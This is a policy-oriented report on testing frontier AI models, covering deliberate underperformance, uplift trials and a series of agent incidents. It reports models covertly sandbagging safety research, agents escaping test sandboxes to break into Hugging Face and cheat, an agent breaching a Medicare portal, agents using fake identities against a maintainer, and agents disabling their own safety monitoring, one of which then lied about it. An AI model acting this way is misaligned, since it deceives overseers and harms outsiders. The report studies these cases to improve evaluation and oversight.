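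The evaluators then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, this time including Cedar. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task recovered the full performance of both underperformers. The team ran out of time to try this on the second, Oak, so researchers established that result only afterwards. Training on a different task was less reliable, because it did not help when a model underperformed on only one kind of task. Testers therefore need demonstrations of the specific capability that concerns them.

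The evaluators did poorly at deciding whether a model's low score was deliberate. Fine-tuning complicated that decision because it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, by 10 points in one case. This is less of a problem for a developer deciding on safeguards, who mainly needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its first score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train the model on the tested task for this purpose. They could not estimate how often the method would fail, because they had only one team of evaluators and ten models, including five from a practice round.

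### How far planted capabilities resemble natural ones

A password-locked model follows a simple rule, and its makers trained it to do the hidden task well. A natural capability may be less prominent inside the model and may depend on context in more complicated ways, so one demonstration might not bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with small models on a toy task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, but the number was still small.

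Planted models can also make the tester's job unrealistically hard. Taylor and colleagues note that training a model directly to underperform leaves no written reasoning about underperforming for a monitor to read, whereas a model that planned to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning. However, such a model might also adapt to attempts at elicitation, which a password-locked model does not do.

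Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied a Qwen model that nobody had tampered with and that sometimes falsely states that it has run code. Their ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this. After fine-tuning that updated only 5% of the trainable parameters, the behaviour reached 64% of the level produced by full fine-tuning, while two other behaviours, which the model was not known to have, stayed at zero. The experiment tested a tendency rather than a capability, but it suggests that light fine-tuning can expose hidden traits that nobody planted.

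Deliberate underperformance may also occur in models where researchers did not plant it. In November, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed evidence that OpenAI's model did worse than it could on such tasks without disclosing it. These tasks differ from tests for dangerous capabilities, so the evidence does not show that the model's cyber or biological scores are too low, but it makes it harder to assume that a released model always performs as well as it can.

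### Revealing a capability or creating one

Fine-tuning can also lead testers to overestimate what a model could already do. The password raised Oak's score on cyber exercises by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. On tic-tac-toe, many models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. In such cases, the training may have taught the model something as well as revealing existing capabilities.

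Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a way to draw the line. They borrow the idea of free energy from physics to describe training as a balance between two pressures, one towards answers that earn a high reward and one towards staying close to the original model. The best balance gives each answer a new probability:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

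A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose the original model produces a working exploit in 1 of 1,000 attempts and a useless one in the other 999. The working exploit becomes the more common answer once its reward exceeds that of a useless one by more than β × ln(999), or about 6.9β. The success rate then rises from 0.1% to over 50%, although the original model could already produce the exploit. If the original probability had been zero, no reward could have raised it.

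A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so zero probability is too strict a test of what it cannot produce. Li and Liu instead consider the set of outputs a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes outputs in this set more frequent, while creation adds new ones. A long attack in which every step is unlikely falls near the boundary between the two, because ordinary sampling might never complete it but a search that saves promising partial attempts could.

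Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning creates capabilities, since it can find strategies that no human demonstrated. Li and Liu accept that it can contribute, but they attribute the new capabilities to the search, tools or new information that accompany the reward. The weakness of their criterion is that which capabilities count as reachable depends on how many attempts someone can make. A tester who makes a hundred attempts is unlikely to find an exploit that appears once in a million, but an attacker who makes ten million is likely to find it. Li and Liu acknowledge that reachability is relative, and they offer no single method of estimating it.

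In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring how much useful information a model absorbs during fine-tuning, which is easier. They add up the bits the model needs to encode each correct answer just before it trains on it, then subtract the bits the fine-tuned model would need for the same number of new examples.

Experiments in *Bits That Count* found that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. For example, a model might be trained on 100 questions with four options each, where encoding each correct answer takes 2 bits if the model is guessing and 0.2 bits once it is fully trained. If the model improves fully after the first question, it has absorbed 2 + 99 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.2 = 1.8 bits. If it guesses through the first 50 questions before improving,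 it has absorbed 90 bits. Both models end up equally good, but the first probably had the ability already. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of a performance gap. A capability that so little training can unlock is also available to attackers with few resources.

### What a developer could have found

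The distinction matters when someone uses a released model to break into servers and an investigator asks whether the developer should have known the model could do this. If a few demonstrations or a few hundred attempts would have revealed the ability, the developer could have found it before release, and a duty to consider foreseeable misuse can reasonably cover it. If the ability came from attack records that a customer collected and trained the model on, no test of the original model would have shown it. Under Barrett and colleagues' rule for dividing responsibility, the customer would then be responsible for testing. An investigator could check which case applies by testing the original weights with only the methods known at the release date, provided the developer had kept the weights and the test records.

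A prompting method invented a year after release is a harder case. The ability it reveals was in the model all along, so this is elicitation by Li and Liu's criterion, but no tester could have used the method before release. It would be unfair to blame the developer for missing that method, but fairer to expect the developer to know that new methods keep appearing and to leave a margin for them.

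Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability only if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, as one containing a dictionary would in a translation test. This definition excludes abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, so it suits a model that people can reach only through a chat window but is too narrow for published weights, which anyone can fine-tune.

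### How much elicitation is enough

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says testers should look for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting and computing. It acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point at which to stop. Testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker, adjusted for quality, but the paper calls this probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. It leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

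*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* agrees with Sharkey and colleagues that tests cannot establish that a capability is absent, and adds that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal. One might still be able to defend the narrower claim that a certain kind of attacker is unlikely to elicit the capability with present methods.

To support the narrower claim, a developer has to compare its testers with the attacker. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. No team can represent the whole research community, which will keep publishing better elicitation methods, so developers have to repeat the tests as those methods appear. Retesting works only while the weights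 are secure on the developer's servers, because nobody can recall published weights.

A standard that adopted this approach would have to require developers to describe the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for tying its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers, but called for more detail on those resources and on how much computing went into fine-tuning. "A motivated bad actor" could mean one person with $500 or a state agency with its own data centre, and the two require very different tests.

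Planting hidden capabilities in models could help measure how well testers find them. If a team found the planted capability in all 29 of 29 randomly chosen models, a regulator could say with 95% confidence that the team finds at least 90% of such capabilities, because a team with a lower success rate would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. The figure would apply only to capabilities hidden in similar ways.

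## Studies of what people achieve with a model's help

Misuse usually involves a person, who has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and do whatever the model cannot. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. AISI (2024), then called the UK's AI Safety Institute, planned such studies to find out what models add to existing tools such as internet search.

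### How an uplift study works

A typical study has five steps:

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, such as novices or trained biologists.
2. They choose a comparison. Usually one group has a model and the internet, and the other has the internet alone.
3. They assign people to the groups at random, so that any difference in talent or motivation between the groups is due to chance.
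4. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had a model.
5. The researchers estimate the difference between the groups, with an interval showing the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

A null result from groups of ten is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 5 of 10 people succeed with a model and 2 of 10 without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 17% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, so they would report no significant effect, although the success rate more than doubled. The same percentages in groups of 100 would be strong evidence that the model helped.

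Groups of that size have been common in developers' own tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a human uplift trial, with 8 to 10 people per group. Academic and government studies tend to be larger. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies about 16 studies. These had a median of 110 participants and ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000.

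### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of whether models help people with hands-on laboratory work ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Neither group was taught the techniques.

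The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of a difference in the models' favour at least as large as the one observed if the models had no effect.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

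For the three core tasks together, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with models making novices much less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but only nine people in the trial succeeded. They calculated that a trial with so few successes would detect a doubling of the odds 36% of the time and a tripling 73% of the time.

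On more detailed measures, people who had the models were further ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks. The estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, and it makes a very large one unlikely for these users and models.

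Predicting what newer models will do depends partly on knowing why the benefit was small. If novices fail because they lack manual skill, better advice may not help them much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks. The original analysis recorded that 56 people with models got past a planning step, which needs only a computer, and that 12 of them went on to succeed. The re-examination found that 27 people had used the wrong components in their last attempt and four more the wrong method. Only 29 had a workable plan, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%, not 21%.

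Those 29 may also have been more careful than the other participants, who might not have done as well even with a correct plan. But wrong advice from the models was clearly part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poor prompts better, and they expect future trials to show more uplift.

### Biology and weapons planning on a computer

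Models helped novices much more when the whole task was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested models from about the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices' accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with models. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, although the paper and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), both describe it as how many times more accurate novices were with models.

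The effect is large, but the study had few participants. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who could program, did the coding tasks, typically one each.

A different approach is to ask people to plan an attack and have experts judge the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this kind, done for Amazon with 527 non-experts and an unreleased model. Participants worked on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. In each field, one group planned with the internet, a second planned with the model, and a third planned with the internet and revised the plan with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

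An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test. Yet experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model's instructions as expert-level in each of the four fields. A tester who graded only the instructions would have flagged all four fields, including the three where the plans showed no material uplift. The test is strict, however, because a model that greatly improved new plans but not revised ones would not meet it. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and a repeat of the study found the model below the thresholds.

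A study's comparison group determines what it can measure. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared novices who used the company's new model with novices who used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The company reported a small sample and a significant outlier, and concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The design cannot support that conclusion, because two models that help equally would produce the same result as two that don't help at all. Distinguishing these cases would require a group that used neither model.

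### Novices and technical users in cyber tests

Aisi commissioned RAND to run a similar trial on hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave security exercises to 157 novices and technical users between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical users. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

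Few of these differences were statistically significant. An even split of the 157 people by skill and AI access would give groups of about 39, and an 18-point difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which suggests that the models helped them more with starting than with finishing. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages.

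Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a test of newer software on the same exercises. Claude Code, an agent that can run commands, used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to solve every exercise in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Its operator supplied no real knowledge of security. Participants in the trial had eight hours and a chatbot. Because the newer test changed both the model and the way people used it, it does not show how much each contributed. It did make the trial's reassuring result out of date for anyone able to install the agent. More capable models have followed, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's Zero Energy range.

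### Whether skill increases the benefit

Novices have more to learn from a model, but skilled users ask better questions and spot more mistakes, so either group could plausibly gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that these skills may let people with some university training in biology gain more than complete novices. RAND's cyber trial offers weak evidence of the opposite.

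*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports competition results from Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, and found large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The agents were not assigned at random, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways.

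Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote protocols for a difficult virology procedure. Twelve people used the new model without its safeguards, and six had only the internet. Graders checked for 18 errors, each of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, significantly fewer than those written with the internet alone, but well above the 1.8 at which Anthropic would have considered the result notable. A group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, while an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. This gap may not reflect a difference between the models, because each group had ten people and the earlier group had four days instead of three.

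There is little evidence on whether it helps to train people to use a model, as distinct from training them in the subject. Everyone in the laboratory trial took the same four-hour course on using language models, so the trial cannot show what the course added. Participants who had more previous experience with the models, or who used them most, did not clearly benefit more. However, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out why an experiment was failing. An attacker who spent months learning to use a model could do better than these participants did.

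Zhang and colleagues found that novices scored 10% alone and 41% with models on a test of knowledge about human pathogens, against 31% for experts with the internet. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices. The study also found stronger signs that users leave some of a model's ability unused. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while a model alone scored 49%. Anthropic's biologists likewise did no better than the same model working as an agent, which averaged 4.0 errors. For tasks like these, a study of ordinary users can underestimate what someone could achieve by accepting the model's answers.

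### Persuasion experiments

Persuasion is easier to study than weapons because researchers can safely and directly measure its effect on thousands of people. They can also vary the model's prompt and training separately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model had smaller effects.

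These percentages are relative, so if a conversation normally moved opinion by 8 points, a 51% increase would bring that to about 12 and a 27% increase to about 10. The methods worked by getting the model to include more information, and where they made it more persuasive they also made it less accurate. This is good experimental evidence that prompts and later training change how much a model can influence its users. A test of the standard chatbot would miss much of the effect that a political campaign could get from the same model.

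*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the human experts. The studies used written dialogue, so the debaters could not use voice, appearance or manner.

### What the studies add, and why they date

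Uplift studies record whether novices think to ask a model a question, believe its answer and can act on it, whereas benchmarks measure only the model's answers to a tester's questions. Logs from uplift studies also show where people get stuck. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should concentrate on how different people interact with AI, since this helps explain who would benefit and why. Even a small study can help with this, although it cannot reliably estimate the average effect.

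These trials are slow and fairly expensive. METR (2026), drawing on a co-author's experience of the laboratory trial, says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Developing a leading biology benchmark costs about the same, but testers can rerun it on each new model within days. METR suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests in between. It suggests this only for releases that a company can later reverse or restrict, which excludes published weights.

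Models can also change during a study. Participants in the laboratory trial got GPT-5 on day 28, so the result mixes the effects of different model generations. Paskov and colleagues identify this as the difficulty most specific to language models, since a drug does not change halfway through a medical trial. The comparison group is also becoming harder to maintain, because search engines now put AI answers above their results, and researchers have to block those answers to create a group that has only the internet. Comparing against that group still shows what models add, but fewer and fewer people use the internet without AI.

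Studies cannot directly test the most serious outcomes because nobody can ethically let volunteers make a weapon. Researchers instead use safer laboratory tasks or ask experts to judge plans on paper. Gupta and colleagues call this limit irreducible. The laboratory trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, either of which could stop an attacker whom the model had helped with everything else. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

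### What a standard could require

An uplift result holds for the people, model version and setting that produced it. A standard could require developers to state all three, including how much training the users had, which safeguards were on and what the comparison group could use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends publishing scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together, with uncertainty intervals. The model-only score would help readers notice when participants had failed to get the best from the model.

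*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify the study's design, the quantity measured or even whether performance rose. The paper sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, and NIST's draft on uplift covers similar topics.

A pass mark should apply to the upper end of the interval, since a developer could otherwise pass by running a study too small to detect an effect. If a standard allowed novices using a model to succeed at most 1.5 times as often as those without one, the laboratory trial would not demonstrate compliance. It found no significant effect, but its interval extended to 2.62 times the success rate without models. The developer would have to run a larger trial, choose tasks that more novices can complete, or add safeguards on the assumption that the model helps.

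## What deployed and internally run systems have shown

Benchmarks and uplift studies measure models in conditions researchers choose. Records of real use also cover tools the developer never supplied and tests that went wrong. These records are harder to interpret because they rarely include a comparison group or a count of the times nothing happened.

### The spread of tools that act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked public tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Developers bundle these tools into programs called MCP servers and share them on sites such as GitHub. Stein searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery, found 73,338 possible servers, and used a language model to discard documentation and unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February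 2026.

Stein sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools help an agent analyse or plan, and action tools change something outside the model, such as by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Action tools were 36% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same work, gives the starting share as 24%. Monthly downloads of all tools grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in roughly a year.

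The 65% is based on server downloads, which record installation rather than use, so it doesn't measure the share of agents' work that consists of actions. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with eight action tools and two reading tools counts as 80% action even if everyone installs it only to read. The figures leave out private tools and most of the connectors built into chatbots. The trend is more believable because it also appears among servers from registered companies, where the share of action tools rose from 21% to 71%.

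Other people often add a tool before the model's developer does. Someone published an unofficial server connecting AI models to Google Calendar in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools in April and August 2025, respectively. For at least four months, an assessment that covered only the developer's own tools would have missed a calendar tool that users could already connect. Some tools carry more risk than a calendar, and the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. People also need less time to write new tools. Over the same period, the share of new servers showing signs that AI helped write them rose from 6% to 62%.

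People may still supervise an agent that has access to a tool. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of deployers usually allowed an agent no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Stein also warns that tracking agents' tools will become less informative as agents rely more on general-purpose ones, such as browser control, and will stop working if agents write their own tools as they need them.

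### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI ran groups of agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and took about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to convert the proof into a form a computer could check.

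OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem and about 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried. Simon Willison, a programmer, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which implies about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes alone. OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model whose running costs are not public, but its executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

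If 10,000 agents shared the work equally, each wrote about 13 million tokens. That is within the range of budgets evaluators already give a single agent, such as the 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's cyber tests. An evaluator could therefore have tested one agent with a realistic budget without finding out what 10,000 could do together.

The case proves that this combination of model, tools, agents and human guidance could solve the problem. It doesn't prove that the number of agents was the reason, because OpenAI did not report giving the same task to a smaller group, and several other things changed along the way:

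- OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.
- Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution.
- Staff used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
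- The general approach came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American.

The Euler result suggests that the model mattered a great deal, since 1% as many agents were enough for a hard problem, though OpenAI considered it easier than Navier–Stokes. To isolate the effect of scale, a researcher would have to fix the model, the hints and the total number of tokens, vary the number of agents and whether they could communicate, and repeat each run. If communication made no difference, running 10,000 agents would amount to making 10,000 separate attempts. Few organisations could afford this experiment with Navier–Stokes, but more could with problems that need less compute.

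For now, the case is a good reason to require developers to report how many agents took part in a test and whether they could communicate, but it gives no basis for a threshold of 10,000 agents or any other number.

### Agents that exceeded their tasks

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked a public model's usual safeguards. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information. The government closed the portal and set up an inquiry, which will also examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according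 to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI's explanation, that "our models took actions we did not intend", does not give a cause.

The Medicare case is hard to fit into standards built around intended use and foreseeable misuse, because it involved no misuse. Product-safety standards do cover hazards that arise during intended use, but an assessor would have seen a hazard in a request for health statistics only if they knew that the model could break into servers and was connected to them.

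The breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, began during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and put the agents in an isolated environment. The agents got out, broke into Hugging Face and looked for information that would let them cheat on the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also entered accounts belonging to customers of two other services. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents go online without permission. OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026).

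Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their incidents to small operational mistakes that let agents go online and to tasks that were too hard or impossible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in Meta's case and three of Anthropic's, Irregular, the contractor that helped run the tests, had left internet access switched on. That one wrong setting gave both developers' models affordances that neither developer had intended. Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was writing new standards for safe testing.

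People disagree about whom to blame for the breach. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the idea that an agent had acted on its own. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said that its models could now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless sufficient safeguards stopped them, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. The two accounts are compatible. Ordinary security practice already treats letting a test continue after an alert as a mistake, so no new AI standard is needed for that. But the mistake would have done much less harm if the model had been unable to break into computer systems.

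### The AI Security Institute's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is unusually informative because it also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. In July, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm.

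The table gives the runs by model. AISI traced two of the actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Mythos 5, so the remaining nine affected runs must have been runs of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model does such things. The zero for the other models is also weak evidence. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in 21% of runs would still have about a 12% chance of showing no misbehavior in nine.

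AISI named several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes in its summary of AISI's technical report that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI is unsure how far the agents' behaviour depended on treating the exercise as fictional. It has since moved to simulations, where researchers can repeat a situation safely. There it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to its summary of the work.

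In this incident, AISI had followed much of the advice to test a model with every tool an attacker could realistically have, and the test itself put outsiders at risk. A standard that calls for extensive tools must therefore also limit what the agent can reach with them. AISI is now adding finer network controls to its cyber exercises, and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

Reduced safeguards and difficult hacking exercises do not explain every case. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that in October OpenAI described two incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

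### Deliberate misuse with added tools

Some users connect tools to a model to do harm. Stein mentions a 2025 cyber-espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which the attackers ran code with the kind of general-purpose tools that programmers use every day. Criminals have also manipulated other people's agents into leaking information or transferring cryptocurrency, in some cases worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The cryptocurrency thefts were possible only because legitimate users had given the agents access to wallets.

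Misuse reports of this kind are good evidence that attackers combine models with ordinary software. It is hard to tell from them how much the software added, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have managed with only a chat window. Developers can also report only what they see on their own services, so their reports omit anyone who runs downloaded weights on a private computer.

### Why the incidents do not give a rate

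According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. It rated two of the latest four "critical", although it did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of what it called "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Nineteen cases in even one billion runs is less than one in 50 million, compared with one in 12 in the AISI exercise. Neither rate is much use for predicting the next deployment. Many of OpenAI's runs may have had no route to the internet, its review may have missed cases, and the published cases are a selection.

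OpenAI's approach to that selection became controversial in September, when outside researchers found that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had known about the episode but did not disclose it because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Later that month, the company published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

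Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This may only mean that Anthropic writes longer system cards. METR also says that published accounts often contain too little information to grade an incident reliably. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can find the causes of incidents. To estimate how often incidents occur, investigators would also need to know how many comparable runs, with the same tools and safeguards, had no incident.

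### The ten incident practices

The US government responded in October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). CAISSI, NIST's centre for advanced models, wrote it with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The ten practices are voluntary and follow the stages of managing an incident:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
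| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; contain or shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Work with affected parties; notify government; inform the public |

The detailed advice closely matches the causes that developers and AISI had reported. It recommends that organisations give agents only the access a task needs, limit network connections to a strict list where possible, and state the limits of the task in the agent's instructions. It also warns them to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The advice is sensible, but it was written after the incidents, so the match is not evidence that it will prevent different ones. The rule on access is also open to dispute in a capability test, where the evaluator may believe that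 the task needs the open internet.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed for the security challenges that agents create. The Forum's own practices only partly support this. Of the ten technical controls listed under the first practice, nine refer to existing NIST guidance. The tenth advises giving agents clear instructions about scope, which had no obvious place in standards written for ordinary software. It looks as though drafters can close much of this gap by extending existing standards.

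The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The Medicare, Hugging Face and AISI cases fit this definition. The espionage campaign does not, because the attackers directed the model. A theft in which a criminal plants instructions for someone else's agent does not fit either. An organisation could therefore follow all ten practices and still have no plan for misuse.

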